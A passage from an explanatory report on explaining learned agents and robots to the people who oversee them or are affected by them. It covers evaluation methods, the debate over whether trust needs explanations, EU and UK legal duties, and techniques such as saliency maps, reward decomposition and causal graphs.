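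An agent may take thousands of actions, so predicting one of them may reveal little about whether a person understands its strategy. Predicting the agent's goal covers more of its behaviour. To test this, researchers train several agents with different reward functions, including some that people would find irrational, such as getting the soldier killed as soon as possible. Participants then choose which goal a given agent is pursuing. This requires training all those agents, but researchers then know the correct answer. Participants can also predict sub-goals, such as crossing the nearest bridge, which cover more behaviour than a single action but less than the overall goal. Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal and may have to label the correct answers by hand.

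In a counterfactual test, participants say what change to the scene would alter the agent's action. For instance, moving the villager three tiles closer would give the soldier time to attack the nearest skeleton instead. When people and agents work as a team, researchers can measure their joint score or how often they block each other. Researchers can also time the answers in any of these tests, although the times are noisy.

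Satisfaction ratings can't replace such tests because people may like a false explanation as much as a true one. Its errors may show up, however, when people use it to predict what the agent will do. Ratings are still useful, as Gyevnar and Towers accept, because people may ignore an accurate explanation if they find it tiresome.

People who can predict an agent's actions may still oversee it badly. A developer might foresee every command an agent will run and not notice that one of them will corrupt a database. An experiment on oversight therefore also has to measure how often people accept sound actions and, separately, how often they accept faulty ones. A combined rate would hide the damage done by the convincing explanations in the earlier example.

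### Does trust require an explanation?

Lewis and colleagues begin from the view that people should be able to understand an autonomous system's reasoning if they are to accept and trust it. *Towards algorithm auditing* likewise calls clear explanations crucial for users' trust. As a description of how people behave, this is doubtful. Lewis and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which participants leaving a smoke-filled room followed a robot that was plainly malfunctioning, even when it sent them into closets instead of towards the exit signs. The view is more plausible as a claim about when trust is warranted, which one can set out as follows:

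1. People should rely on an agent only where they have good grounds for expecting it to act well.
2. To have good grounds, they must understand how the agent arrives at its actions.
3. With a learned agent, they can gain this understanding only from an explanation added after training.
4. People should therefore rely on a learned agent only where they have such an explanation.

The first premise says little more than that trust should be calibrated. The serious disagreements concern the other two.

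The philosopher Alex John London rejects the second premise for medicine. As Hatherley and colleagues recount the argument, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know why lithium stabilises mood. Whether a treatment works matters more to patients than how it works. London therefore argues that choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler exposes patients to needless risk, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". He would still restrict each opaque system to the specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate.

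Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate system does not necessarily make patients healthier, because doctors may misread its output or refuse to use it. In one study they cite, some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious regions for them to examine, and did not need it to be very accurate. A less accurate system that doctors understand might therefore do patients more good. This is a fair correction, and it means that people should measure the results of doctors and model together rather than the model's accuracy. But much of London's position still holds, because a hospital would have to compare patients' outcomes to find out whether the system doctors understand does more good, and those outcomes are also evidence of performance.

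Learned agents present a harder problem for London's argument, because two agents with the same success rate can differ in how predictably they fail. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times and score the consistency of the outcome as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90 per cent of attempts. One always succeeds on nine kinds of task and always fails on the tenth, so its consistency is 1, and a user can learn not to give it the tenth kind. The other has a 90 per cent chance of success on every task, so its consistency is 0.64, and its user cannot predict which attempts will fail. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

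Their work also suggests how a performance record could become good enough. They measure how well an agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures. If the separation were sharp, a developer could check only the changes about which the agent expressed low confidence, without knowing how the network worked. A developer who can test each change thoroughly before using it needs an explanation even less. The second premise is therefore too strong. Understanding is one of several sources of good grounds, and people need it most when an agent meets conditions that its record does not cover and nobody can check the result before it does harm.

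Rudin objects to the third premise because people can understand a learned system without an added explanation if its designers build it to be readable. Rudin argues that they should do so for high-stakes decisions. The best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS learned a list of three rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. Rudin concludes that a readable system can often be as accurate as an unreadable one, particularly for tabular data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in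 New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent, and interpretable results helped the team correct problems in the data.

Camera images and code repositories do not come as such a table, and nobody has produced a short list of rules that can edit software as Codex does. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues, against Rudin, that readable algorithms cannot adequately model many real problems, and that the right choice depends on the task and on what the analyst already knows. Rudin says she has never encountered a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, but her experience comes from fields such as criminal justice, healthcare and finance, where the task is usually a single prediction about a person or a piece of equipment.

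Rudin's proposed policy is milder than the paper's title. For certain high-stakes decisions, it would forbid a black box only where a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations to report the accuracy of readable alternatives. Neither version would rule out Codex, whose users would still depend on tests, action logs and any post hoc explanations that prove faithful. But either version could affect parts of a machine like Digit. Digit may need a neural network to balance, but engineers might be able to write its condition for kneeling as a rule about distance and speed, which a worker could learn before stepping into the aisle.

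## What the law requires

European Union law lets developers train any network they like. It has no rule like the one Rudin proposed, which would forbid an opaque model where a readable one performs equally well. It does require developers and their customers to give certain people information. A business that uses a system may be entitled to instructions, and a person refused a loan may be entitled to reasons, but someone whom a learned agent merely obstructs is usually entitled to very little information.

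### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally. If a firm buys an AI recruitment agent and an employee runs it on the firm's instructions, the firm is the deployer, not the employee.

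The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as filtering job applications or assessing creditworthiness. Others are high-risk because they are products that an independent body must assess before sale, or safety components of such products.

Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that deployers can interpret a system's output and use it appropriately (current wording, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 13*). Providers must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that might reduce that accuracy, and how to collect and read its logs. In Lee and See's terms, this is mostly information about performance and purpose. The instructions must describe the system's capacity to explain its output only "where applicable",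 so Article 13 does not clearly oblige a provider to build an explanation method.

Article 14 also binds providers, but for the benefit of the system's overseers. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to halt it "in a safe state", which for a two-legged robot may rule out cutting the power. These abilities roughly match the causal power and epistemic access that effective oversight needs. Under Article 26, the deployer must meet the remaining needs by choosing overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

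Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Its first paragraph requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) counts physical actions as interaction and names humanoid robots, collaborative robots and coding agents as examples. It excludes systems in closed physical environments, such as those built into an industrial machine. A developer who opens Codex hardly needs to be told that it is AI, and the law firm Covington reports that the draft guidelines treated this as possibly obvious for coding assistants restricted to professional developers.

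Under the guidelines, an agent should also disclose the person it is acting for. A provider could contest this addition, because Article 50(1) requires only that people be told they are dealing with AI, and Commission guidelines don't bind the courts. But it may be the more useful of the two disclosures, since it gives people someone to complain to.

Only Article 86 gives an affected individual a right to an explanation. It binds deployers and covers decisions that are based on the output of an Annex III system and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The person must also consider that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as the European Commission's *Article 86* sets out. Critical infrastructure systems are exempt. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists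 these as safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

### The postponed dates

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. By October, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a page it has since updated, the standards bodies had published one of them, on quality management. The amendments moved some dates and left others alone:

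| Provision | Owed by | Owed to | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, Annex III uses | Provider | Deployer and its overseers | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, regulated products | Provider | Deployer and its overseers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 50(1) | Provider | People who interact with the system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
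| Article 86 | Deployer | Person affected by a decision | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but see below |

The amendments did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86, so formally the article already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A deployer could therefore argue that no system yet falls under Article 86. An applicant could answer that Annex III already lists the systems, and that the legislators chose not to postpone this right when they postponed much else.

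A second, longer-lasting difficulty comes from the amended Article 111, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If a high-risk system was already on the market before the relevant start date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) The wording refers to the whole regulation, not just the technical requirements. Read literally, it could exempt the deployer of an older recruitment system from Article 86 until the system's design changes significantly.

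### Automated decisions under the GDPR

For now, the firmer right to reasons comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific legislation. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice interpreted this broadly in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract.

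Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. When an automated decision is allowed under the exceptions for contract or consent, Article 22(3) guarantees at least human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a way to contest the result, but it does not mention explanations. Recital 71 does, but recitals only help to interpret a regulation and create no rights. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi therefore argued in 2017 that people could claim only general information about how a system works. Selbst and Powles replied that year by citing Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". They argued that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

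The CJEU largely settled this point in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria automatically assessed her credit standing. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the central passage, which requires a company to explain concisely and intelligibly the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

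Under that test, an explanation must be both faithful and comprehensible. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible account of how such systems generally work. The explanation must also be intelligible, so a company cannot comply by handing over its algorithm, and the Court held that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could instead tell the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains, a company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the competing interests.

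A *general* right to explanation is still doubtful. The ruling concerns automated decisions under Article 22, so it does not cover decisions in which a person plays a real part, or actions too minor to affect anyone significantly. The main advantage of Article 86 of the AI Act is that it does not require the decision to be solely automated. But it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc argues that it will have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

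### Machines and vehicles

A robot's movements are rarely decisions about a named person, so the rules for robots come mostly from product law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and binds manufacturers. It comes close to requiring reasons, because a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" that works with some autonomy must, where relevant, communicate its planned actions, such as "what it is going to do and why", to its operators.

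Operators here include the people who run, maintain or move the machine, but not passers-by. It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that stops learning before the machine leaves the factory, as Digit's motion controller might. If it doesn't, the duty would not apply to many robots with learned behaviour.

The same regulation requires software-based safety systems to allow recording of data about their safety-related decisions. The data must be kept for a year, solely to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine must be able to receive information remotely and stop the machine or send it to a safe position.

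The 2026 amendments also mean that Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to high-risk AI systems in machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that the existing health and safety requirements remain in force until then.

New cars in the EU must carry an event data recorder, which stores data such as speed and braking from just before, during and just after a collision. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, adds a second recorder that runs throughout automated driving. It logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. Some entries include a reason, but only as a category such as "system failure" or "driver braked". An investigator can use the log to establish whether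 the person or the system was driving at a given moment, but not to find out why the system failed to recognise a cyclist.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 mainly sets out who is responsible for a self-driving vehicle. Ministers may authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally, under safety principles that must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A company is then responsible for how the vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for driving offences while the vehicle drives itself. Regulators can demand information from the company, and giving them false or misleading safety information is an offence. The Act also creates inspectors, who investigate incidents to reduce future risk rather than to assign blame. It gives a pedestrian no right to an explanation of why a car pulled out, though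 an inspector may eventually publish one. The government has planned full implementation for the second half of 2027.

The voluntary standard IEEE 7001, which the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021, comes closer to what people beside a robot might want. It grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for different groups, including users, the general public, accident investigators and lawyers. For ordinary users the levels run roughly as follows:

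| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual with general principles and example situations |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | On request, a brief account of why the system just acted as it did |
| 4 | On request, an account of what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation adapted to the user and the circumstances |

Article 13's instructions resemble Level 1 of the standard, and the Machinery Regulation's "what and why" is nearer to Level 5. Meeting a level shows that a function exists, but somebody would still have to test whether its answers are faithful. The standard has no legal force, although a city could require a certain level before allowing robots on its streets.

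### A delivery robot blocks a pavement

Suppose that in spring 2027 a newly sold delivery robot stops across a narrow pavement in an EU city, and a wheelchair user cannot get past. She wants it to move, and later she may want to know why it stopped.

If the robot can respond to people, Article 50 entitles her to know that it is an AI system, though this is probably obvious already and would not clear the pavement. Under the Commission's guidelines, she might also learn whom the robot is working for. This right could shrink from August 2028, when the classification of products as high-risk takes effect, because the amended Act then exempts high-risk systems in machinery from nearly all its provisions, including Article 50. Article 50 would presumably still cover a separate system that lets the robot talk and has no safety function.

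She has no claim under Article 86, because steering a delivery robot is not a use listed in Annex III. If the robot's cameras filmed her, the GDPR lets her ask for her personal data. To obtain the logic behind the stop as well, she would have to show that the stop was an automated decision, based on her data, that affected her significantly. Being forced into the traffic is certainly significant, but the robot may have stopped because of a parked bicycle, in which case the decision was not based on her data.

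The robot's remote supervisor must be able to see the situation and move the robot to safety, which would solve the immediate problem. A national authority can ask for the safety record. But if the fault lay in route planning and every safety system worked, the record may contain nothing about why the robot chose that spot.

People have a stronger legal position if a learned agent injures them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products marketed after 9 December 2026, including software, and lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. The claimant could then obtain logs and technical documents, though an expert would have to turn these into an explanation.

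### A software agent rejects a job applicant

A company's language-model agent might reject a job application and email the applicant. If she can reply and the agent answers, the email counts as direct interaction under the European Commission's account, so the agent should identify itself as an AI and name the company. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act does not apply if the agent only ranks candidates and a recruiter writes to them.

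Under the GDPR, her rights depend on how much the recruiter contributes to the decision. If nobody reviews the rejection, Article 22 applies. The company then needs one of the article's exceptions to justify deciding this way, and she can demand the explanation described in C-203/22. European data-protection authorities do not accept a token human step as a way round this. Article 22 probably still applies if the recruiter approves 300 rejections in ten minutes, but it does not apply if the recruiter reads each application and sometimes overrules the agent. Article 86 is meant to cover that second case too, but she may have to wait until December 2027 to use it, or longer if the company's system is old.

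From that date the company must also tell the applicant that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make the decision. The recruiter must have instructions and the means to override the agent. The agent must log events automatically, and the company must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The applicant has no right under the AI Act to see them. The logs are for monitoring and for tracing what went wrong, and a log might show only that the agent opened her CV at 10:14 and sent the rejection at 10:15.

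To explain the rejection, the company could follow the Court's suggestion about different data and run the agent again on the same application with one detail changed, such as adding a missing forklift licence. It could run each version several times, because the output may vary. If the agent rejects nearly every copy without the licence and accepts nearly every copy with it, the applicant has a reason that she can check and dispute. This method is better than asking the agent for its reasons and forwarding the reply. The reply would be easy to read, but it would be a new text, which may not describe the "procedure and principles actually applied".

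## Explaining a single action

Several methods for explaining a single action change one part of the input to find out what the action depended on. A company does this when it reruns its recruitment agent with a forklift licence added to the input. Other methods compare the rewards that a network predicts for different actions, or trace an action's effects through a causal model.

No single method answers every question people might ask about an agent's action. Suppose a hospital robot waits at the end of a corridor while a nurse walks towards it. A bystander could ask what in the camera image made it wait, what it would have gained or lost by passing her, or what would have had to be different in the scene for it to go ahead.

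### Saliency maps

Saliency maps deal with the image. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made them for agents that play old console games such as *Pong* from the pixels on the screen. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on the current frame and record its logits, the raw scores for each action that the network then converts into probabilities.
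2. Blur a small patch of the frame, leave the earlier frames alone, and record the logits again.
3. Score the patch by how far the logits moved.
4. Repeat this for patches across the whole frame, and draw the scores over it as colour.

If I is the original input, I′ the input with one patch blurred, and z the list of logits, the patch's score is

S = ½ ‖z(I) − z(I′)‖²

that is, half the sum of the squared changes. Say the robot's logits are 1 for passing and 3 for waiting. If blurring the nurse changes them to 2.5 and 1.5, her patch scores ½(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.25. Blurring a door sign might give 1.1 and 2.9, for a score of 0.01. On the finished map the nurse glows and the sign is dark.

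Greydanus and colleagues used a blur instead of a grey square because a square adds new edges that the network might respond to. A blur mostly removes information, which makes the position of the ball or the nurse less certain.

The formula has two weaknesses. Squaring discards the direction of the change, so the map doesn't show whether the nurse's presence favoured waiting or passing. And because action probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, a patch that raised both logits by the same amount would score highly without making either action more likely. Greydanus and colleagues used logits anyway because logits gave sharper maps.

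The researchers also tested the maps on a case where they knew the right answer. They trained some agents on frames with "hint pixels" at the top, which encoded the move an expert agent would most likely make. Control agents saw random values there. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but in all three games they tried, the maps highlighted the hint pixels for the agents that relied on them.

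They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing *Breakout*, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. After watching the plain videos, 35.5 per cent said the control agent had the more robust strategy. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 58.1 per cent did. Everyone saw the plain videos first and there was no comparison group, so seeing the videos a second time might account for some of the increase.

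### Testing what the maps suggest

With the hint pixels, the researchers knew in advance what the map ought to highlight. More often, people look at a map and then think of an explanation that fits it. The *Pong* agent, for example, often won with a shot that its computer opponent could not return. While the agent set up this shot, the map highlighted its paddle and barely anything else, even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that exploited a predictable opponent. This may well be right, but testing it requires changing how the opponent moves and seeing whether the shot still works.

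Researchers seldom run experiments to test the explanations they draw from saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims that 11 papers had based on saliency maps of game-playing agents. Forty of the claims went beyond identifying what was salient and proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

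Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations. They used versions of Atari games in which they could change the state of the game, for instance by moving an object. The agent still saw a normal screen, whereas a blurred patch would never appear in play. They made three types of saliency map, and the results from all three types cast doubt on the explanations.

Atrey and colleagues tested the popular explanation that *Breakout* agents learn to aim at tunnels, the gaps in the wall through which the ball can get behind the bricks. Tunnels light up on the saliency map, and if the agent had a general concept of a tunnel, a tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel's brightness changed with its position, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore it.

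The other two explanations came from *Amidar*, a maze game with enemies to avoid. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes altered how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, but the score's saliency over time stayed close to the original pattern. The correlations between changes in reward and saliency were only 0.04 to 0.27.

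Enemies near the player also seemed brighter on the saliency map, which suggested that the agent was watching for danger. Over 1,000 frames, however, distance and saliency were only weakly related. For one of the five enemies, the correlation was statistically significant and in the expected direction (−0.28), but it nearly disappeared when the researchers changed the enemies' positions.

None of the three explanations held up in the form people would naturally give it, but a more modest claim did: a bright region contains pixels that change the network's output when altered. The *Amidar* score did affect play, and the map usefully drew attention to it. The *Breakout* result doesn't prove the map wrong, because the agent may have learned to respond to a gap in one particular place. In that case, the mistake was calling this "aiming at tunnels". The tests covered two games and one training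 method, so they can't establish how often such explanations fail, but they do support Atrey and colleagues' recommendation that people use saliency maps to find hypotheses and then test them by other means.

Greydanus and colleagues' maps of a weak *Ms. Pac-Man* agent, for example, showed almost no response to the ghosts. This led them to check the reward function, and they found that the agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it.

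### Reward decomposition

Even a sound saliency map would show only that the nurse mattered. It would not reveal whether the robot waited to avoid hitting her or because its designers penalised it for making people step aside. Many reward functions are already sums of such terms, which ordinary training lumps into one number. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep them apart, so that the agent learns a separate Q-value for each component c:

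Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The agent still chooses the action with the highest total. The corridor robot might have these values:

| Component | Passing | Waiting | Waiting minus passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Collision | −5 | −0.5 | +4.5 |
| Courtesy | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | 2 | 4.5 | +2.5 |

Waiting scores 2.5 points higher because of the difference in the last column. If the penalty for a collision is 100 points, the −5 corresponds to a 5 per cent chance that the robot would hit the nurse, not a certainty, ignoring discounting.

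With ten or more components, the last column would be tedious to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation as the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. Here the only disadvantage is the lost progress, at 3. The collision advantage is 4.5, which is enough to outweigh it, so the explanation can leave out courtesy. The robot waited because the lower risk of collision outweighed the slower progress. If the collision advantage were only 2.5, the explanation would also need courtesy, which would add 1 and bring the total to 3.5.

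*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares moving left with moving left while firing for an agent trained on *Gopher*, another Atari game. Moving left alone had an advantage of 0.396 on the gopher component and a disadvantage of 0.047 on the ground component. The gopher therefore accounts for the choice, but the numbers do not show what about its position mattered or when the reward is expected. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) proposes splitting the Q-value by future time step instead, and suggests that later work could combine the two approaches.

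The accuracy of the components depends on how they are trained. An earlier algorithm, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), trains each component as though the agent will go on to do whatever is best for that component alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that, in a small grid game with treasure and gold, an HRA agent standing directly below the treasure kept walking into a wall. It did so because taking the treasure would have ended the game, and its gold component predicted that it could still collect some gold if the game continued. The researchers' own algorithm instead updates every component on the assumption that the agent will take the action with the highest total value. They prove that the components then converge to the correct values when those values are stored in a table.

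A third algorithm, decomposed SARSA, learns the value of the agent's behaviour during training, including its random exploratory moves. Its value components can therefore contain penalties for mistakes that the trained agent never makes.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), which adds reward components to summaries of an agent's behaviour, reports that in a driving environment, an agent trained with HRA learned about as well as one trained on a single reward. This is reassuring about the agent's driving, but good performance does not rule out such errors in the reward components.

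When the components are accurate, a developer can use them to learn things that are hard to learn otherwise. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents to land a spacecraft in the game *Lunar Lander*. The game rewards landing and penalizes crashing, but it also gives shaping rewards, intermediate bonuses similar to those in the Overcooked-AI training, for things like slowing down and approaching the pad. The agents landed safely, but the shaping rewards almost entirely determined their choices, even close to the ground, where the crash penalty should have mattered most. A designer would want to know this, since the agent might behave badly in situations where slowing down doesn't help it land safely.

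This kind of explanation requires access to the reward function and usually a new round of training, so an outside auditor can rarely produce one. It also depends on the designer's labels. If the term labelled "courtesy" penalises any stop within a metre of a person, an explanation that cites courtesy will mislead a bystander.

### What people learned from maps and bars

Developers can interpret a table of Q-values, but the people in the corridor may not be able to. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) tested both methods on 124 people, none of whom studied computer science or had taken a course in AI. One group saw saliency maps, another saw the reward components as bars, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

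The participants watched an agent play a simple war game, in which a tank chooses what to attack on a map with four quadrants. The tank gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when friends suffer damage. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target. They then saw what it attacked, along with their group's explanation, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end, they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions against four principles, such as attacking enemies rather than friends.

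People who saw both maps and bars described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect). Comparing everyone who saw the bars with everyone who didn't gave clear evidence that the bars helped (p = 0.012). The evidence for the maps was weaker (p = 0.086). People who saw the bars also reported higher mental demand than those who saw only maps.

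Predictions improved less consistently. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. Some of those with both tried to take everything into account, while people without explanations used simpler rules that happened to work. The bars seemed to help when an enemy tank was on the map. Most people expected the agent to deal with the tank, but it ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy. At one of these decisions, only 19 participants predicted correctly, and 68 per cent of them had seen the bars. Because the researchers chose these decisions after seeing the results, chance may explain part of the pattern. No group's predictions improved over the session.

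The bars also exposed a flaw in the agent, which Anderson and colleagues had trained with decomposed SARSA. The bars for damage to friends were strongly negative even for attacks on enemies, although the trained agent apparently never attacked a friend when it had another option. It had sometimes done so at random during training, and its learned values still reflected those attacks. Eight participants noticed the oddity, all of whom had seen the bars. The bars accurately showed the network's values, but anyone who read them as a forecast would have wrongly expected the agent to attack its friends.

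Explanations that take this much effort may suit an investigator better than the nurse in the corridor, because better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions.

### Causal and counterfactual explanations

Reward components don't show how an action is supposed to lead to its reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) adds the intermediate steps with an action-influence graph. Each node is a variable, and each arrow is labelled with the action through which one variable affects another. The main example is a simplified version of *StarCraft II*, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. In the graph, building supply depots increases the number of depots. That number influences how many army units the agent can train, which influences how many enemy units and buildings it destroys.

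The researchers draw the arrows by hand. While the agent trains, regression models learn from its experience how strongly each action affects each variable. The system can then answer two kinds of question:

- **Why this action?** It follows the arrows from the action to the rewards and reports the two ends of the chain, leaving out the middle.
- **Why not that one?** It works out the chain for the alternative action and reports where the two differ.

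In one example, the agent has one supply depot and builds another. Someone asks why it didn't build barracks. The system estimates that barracks would be the better choice with three depots, compares that number with the one depot the agent has, and replies that the agent needs more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

An answer like this gives a purpose, which is what people tend to look for. But the graph describes how the game works, and the agent's network contains no such graph. The stated purpose may fit the action even if the network chose it for another reason. Madumal and colleagues partly address this by checking, in six environments, whether the learned equations can predict the agent's next action. Correct predictions make the graph more useful, but they can't establish that the agent acted for the stated purpose.

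Madumal and colleagues also ran a study in which 120 people watched agents play *StarCraft II* and received either these causal explanations or one of two baseline kinds. According to the survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people given the causal explanations were significantly better at predicting the agent's actions and more satisfied, but did not trust the agent significantly more. As with transparent interfaces, the lack of an effect on trust need not count against the method. The prediction result looks better than Anderson and colleagues' result, but they point out that the *StarCraft* participants answered an online survey and chose from a short list of actions, whereas theirs could pick any object on the map.

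"Why not?" questions concern a different action in the same situation. One can also ask what different situation would have led to a different action, and Saulières reserves the term "counterfactual explanation" for answers to this. He notes that few methods for reinforcement learning provide them. The corridor robot's Q-values offer a start. If nothing else changed, passing would overtake waiting once its collision term rose from −5 to above −2.5. The nurse can't observe a collision term, however. To give her a useful answer, a developer would have to run the policy on scenes in which she is two metres further away, then three, until the robot goes ahead. (People can also put counterfactual queries to a policy graph.)

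Drawing a causal graph by hand takes expertise, and the result may be wrong. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) learns the arrows from recorded play instead. For every pair of variables, a statistical model estimates how a change in one affects the next change in the other, with the remaining variables held fixed. The program draws an arrow only when at least 97.5 per cent of the estimates for that pair lie on the same side of zero. In MicroRTS, a small strategy game, one graph linked more barracks to more long-range units, and more long-range units to fewer heavy enemy units.

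Experts still have to choose the variables. In MicroRTS these are counts of each type of unit, so the graph explains the agent's general strategy but does little to explain why one soldier turned left. The method also assumes that the experts have included every relevant variable. Zhang and colleagues had to add the time elapsed in the game, because variables that rise at the same stage of play could otherwise seem to cause one another. Similarly, if the corridor robot slows down for shiny floors, and nurses are most common where the floors are shiny, a graph without a variable for the floor could show the nurses as the cause, with no sign that a variable was missing.

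Zhang and colleagues are clear that their graphs stand in for the policy's behaviour and do not recover the network's computations. To test the fit, they compared the actions that the models predicted with the agent's actual ones:

| Environment | Variables | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 4 | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel (two-player *Pong*) | 12 | 88.3% | 90.2% |
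| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 80.3% | 86.0% |

The causal models did better than a decision tree in every environment except the simplest, but they still got one action in seven wrong in MicroRTS-Lite.

Eight experienced players of strategy games also tried the system. When asked what would happen a few steps later, they gave eight correct answers out of eight with the causal models and four out of eight without them, even though without them they could look back through earlier states and see SHAP values. If each expert answered one question under each condition, four did better with the causal models and none did worse, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues rightly call the study exploratory. One expert misread a loop between two types of unit as a contradiction until the experimenter explained that it represented a trade-off.

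### Language models as a front end

Most people who want an explanation do not know which of these methods to ask for. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts a language model between the person and the methods. Its test case is a simulated plant in which a trained agent controls two pumps to keep the water in two of four connected tanks at target levels. An operator types a question, and a coordinator built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 selects a tool and fills in its settings. The tools include a version of SHAP, a breakdown of expected reward by component and time, and simulations of what would have happened under different control. Another copy of the language model, the explainer, describes the resulting charts in words. Three more copies write, check and debug code when a question requires it.

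This adds convenience and range. An operator can ask what would have happened if the agent had been more "conservative", a question that older tools can't handle because it doesn't specify an action. The system translates the word into a number α and smooths the agent's actions accordingly:

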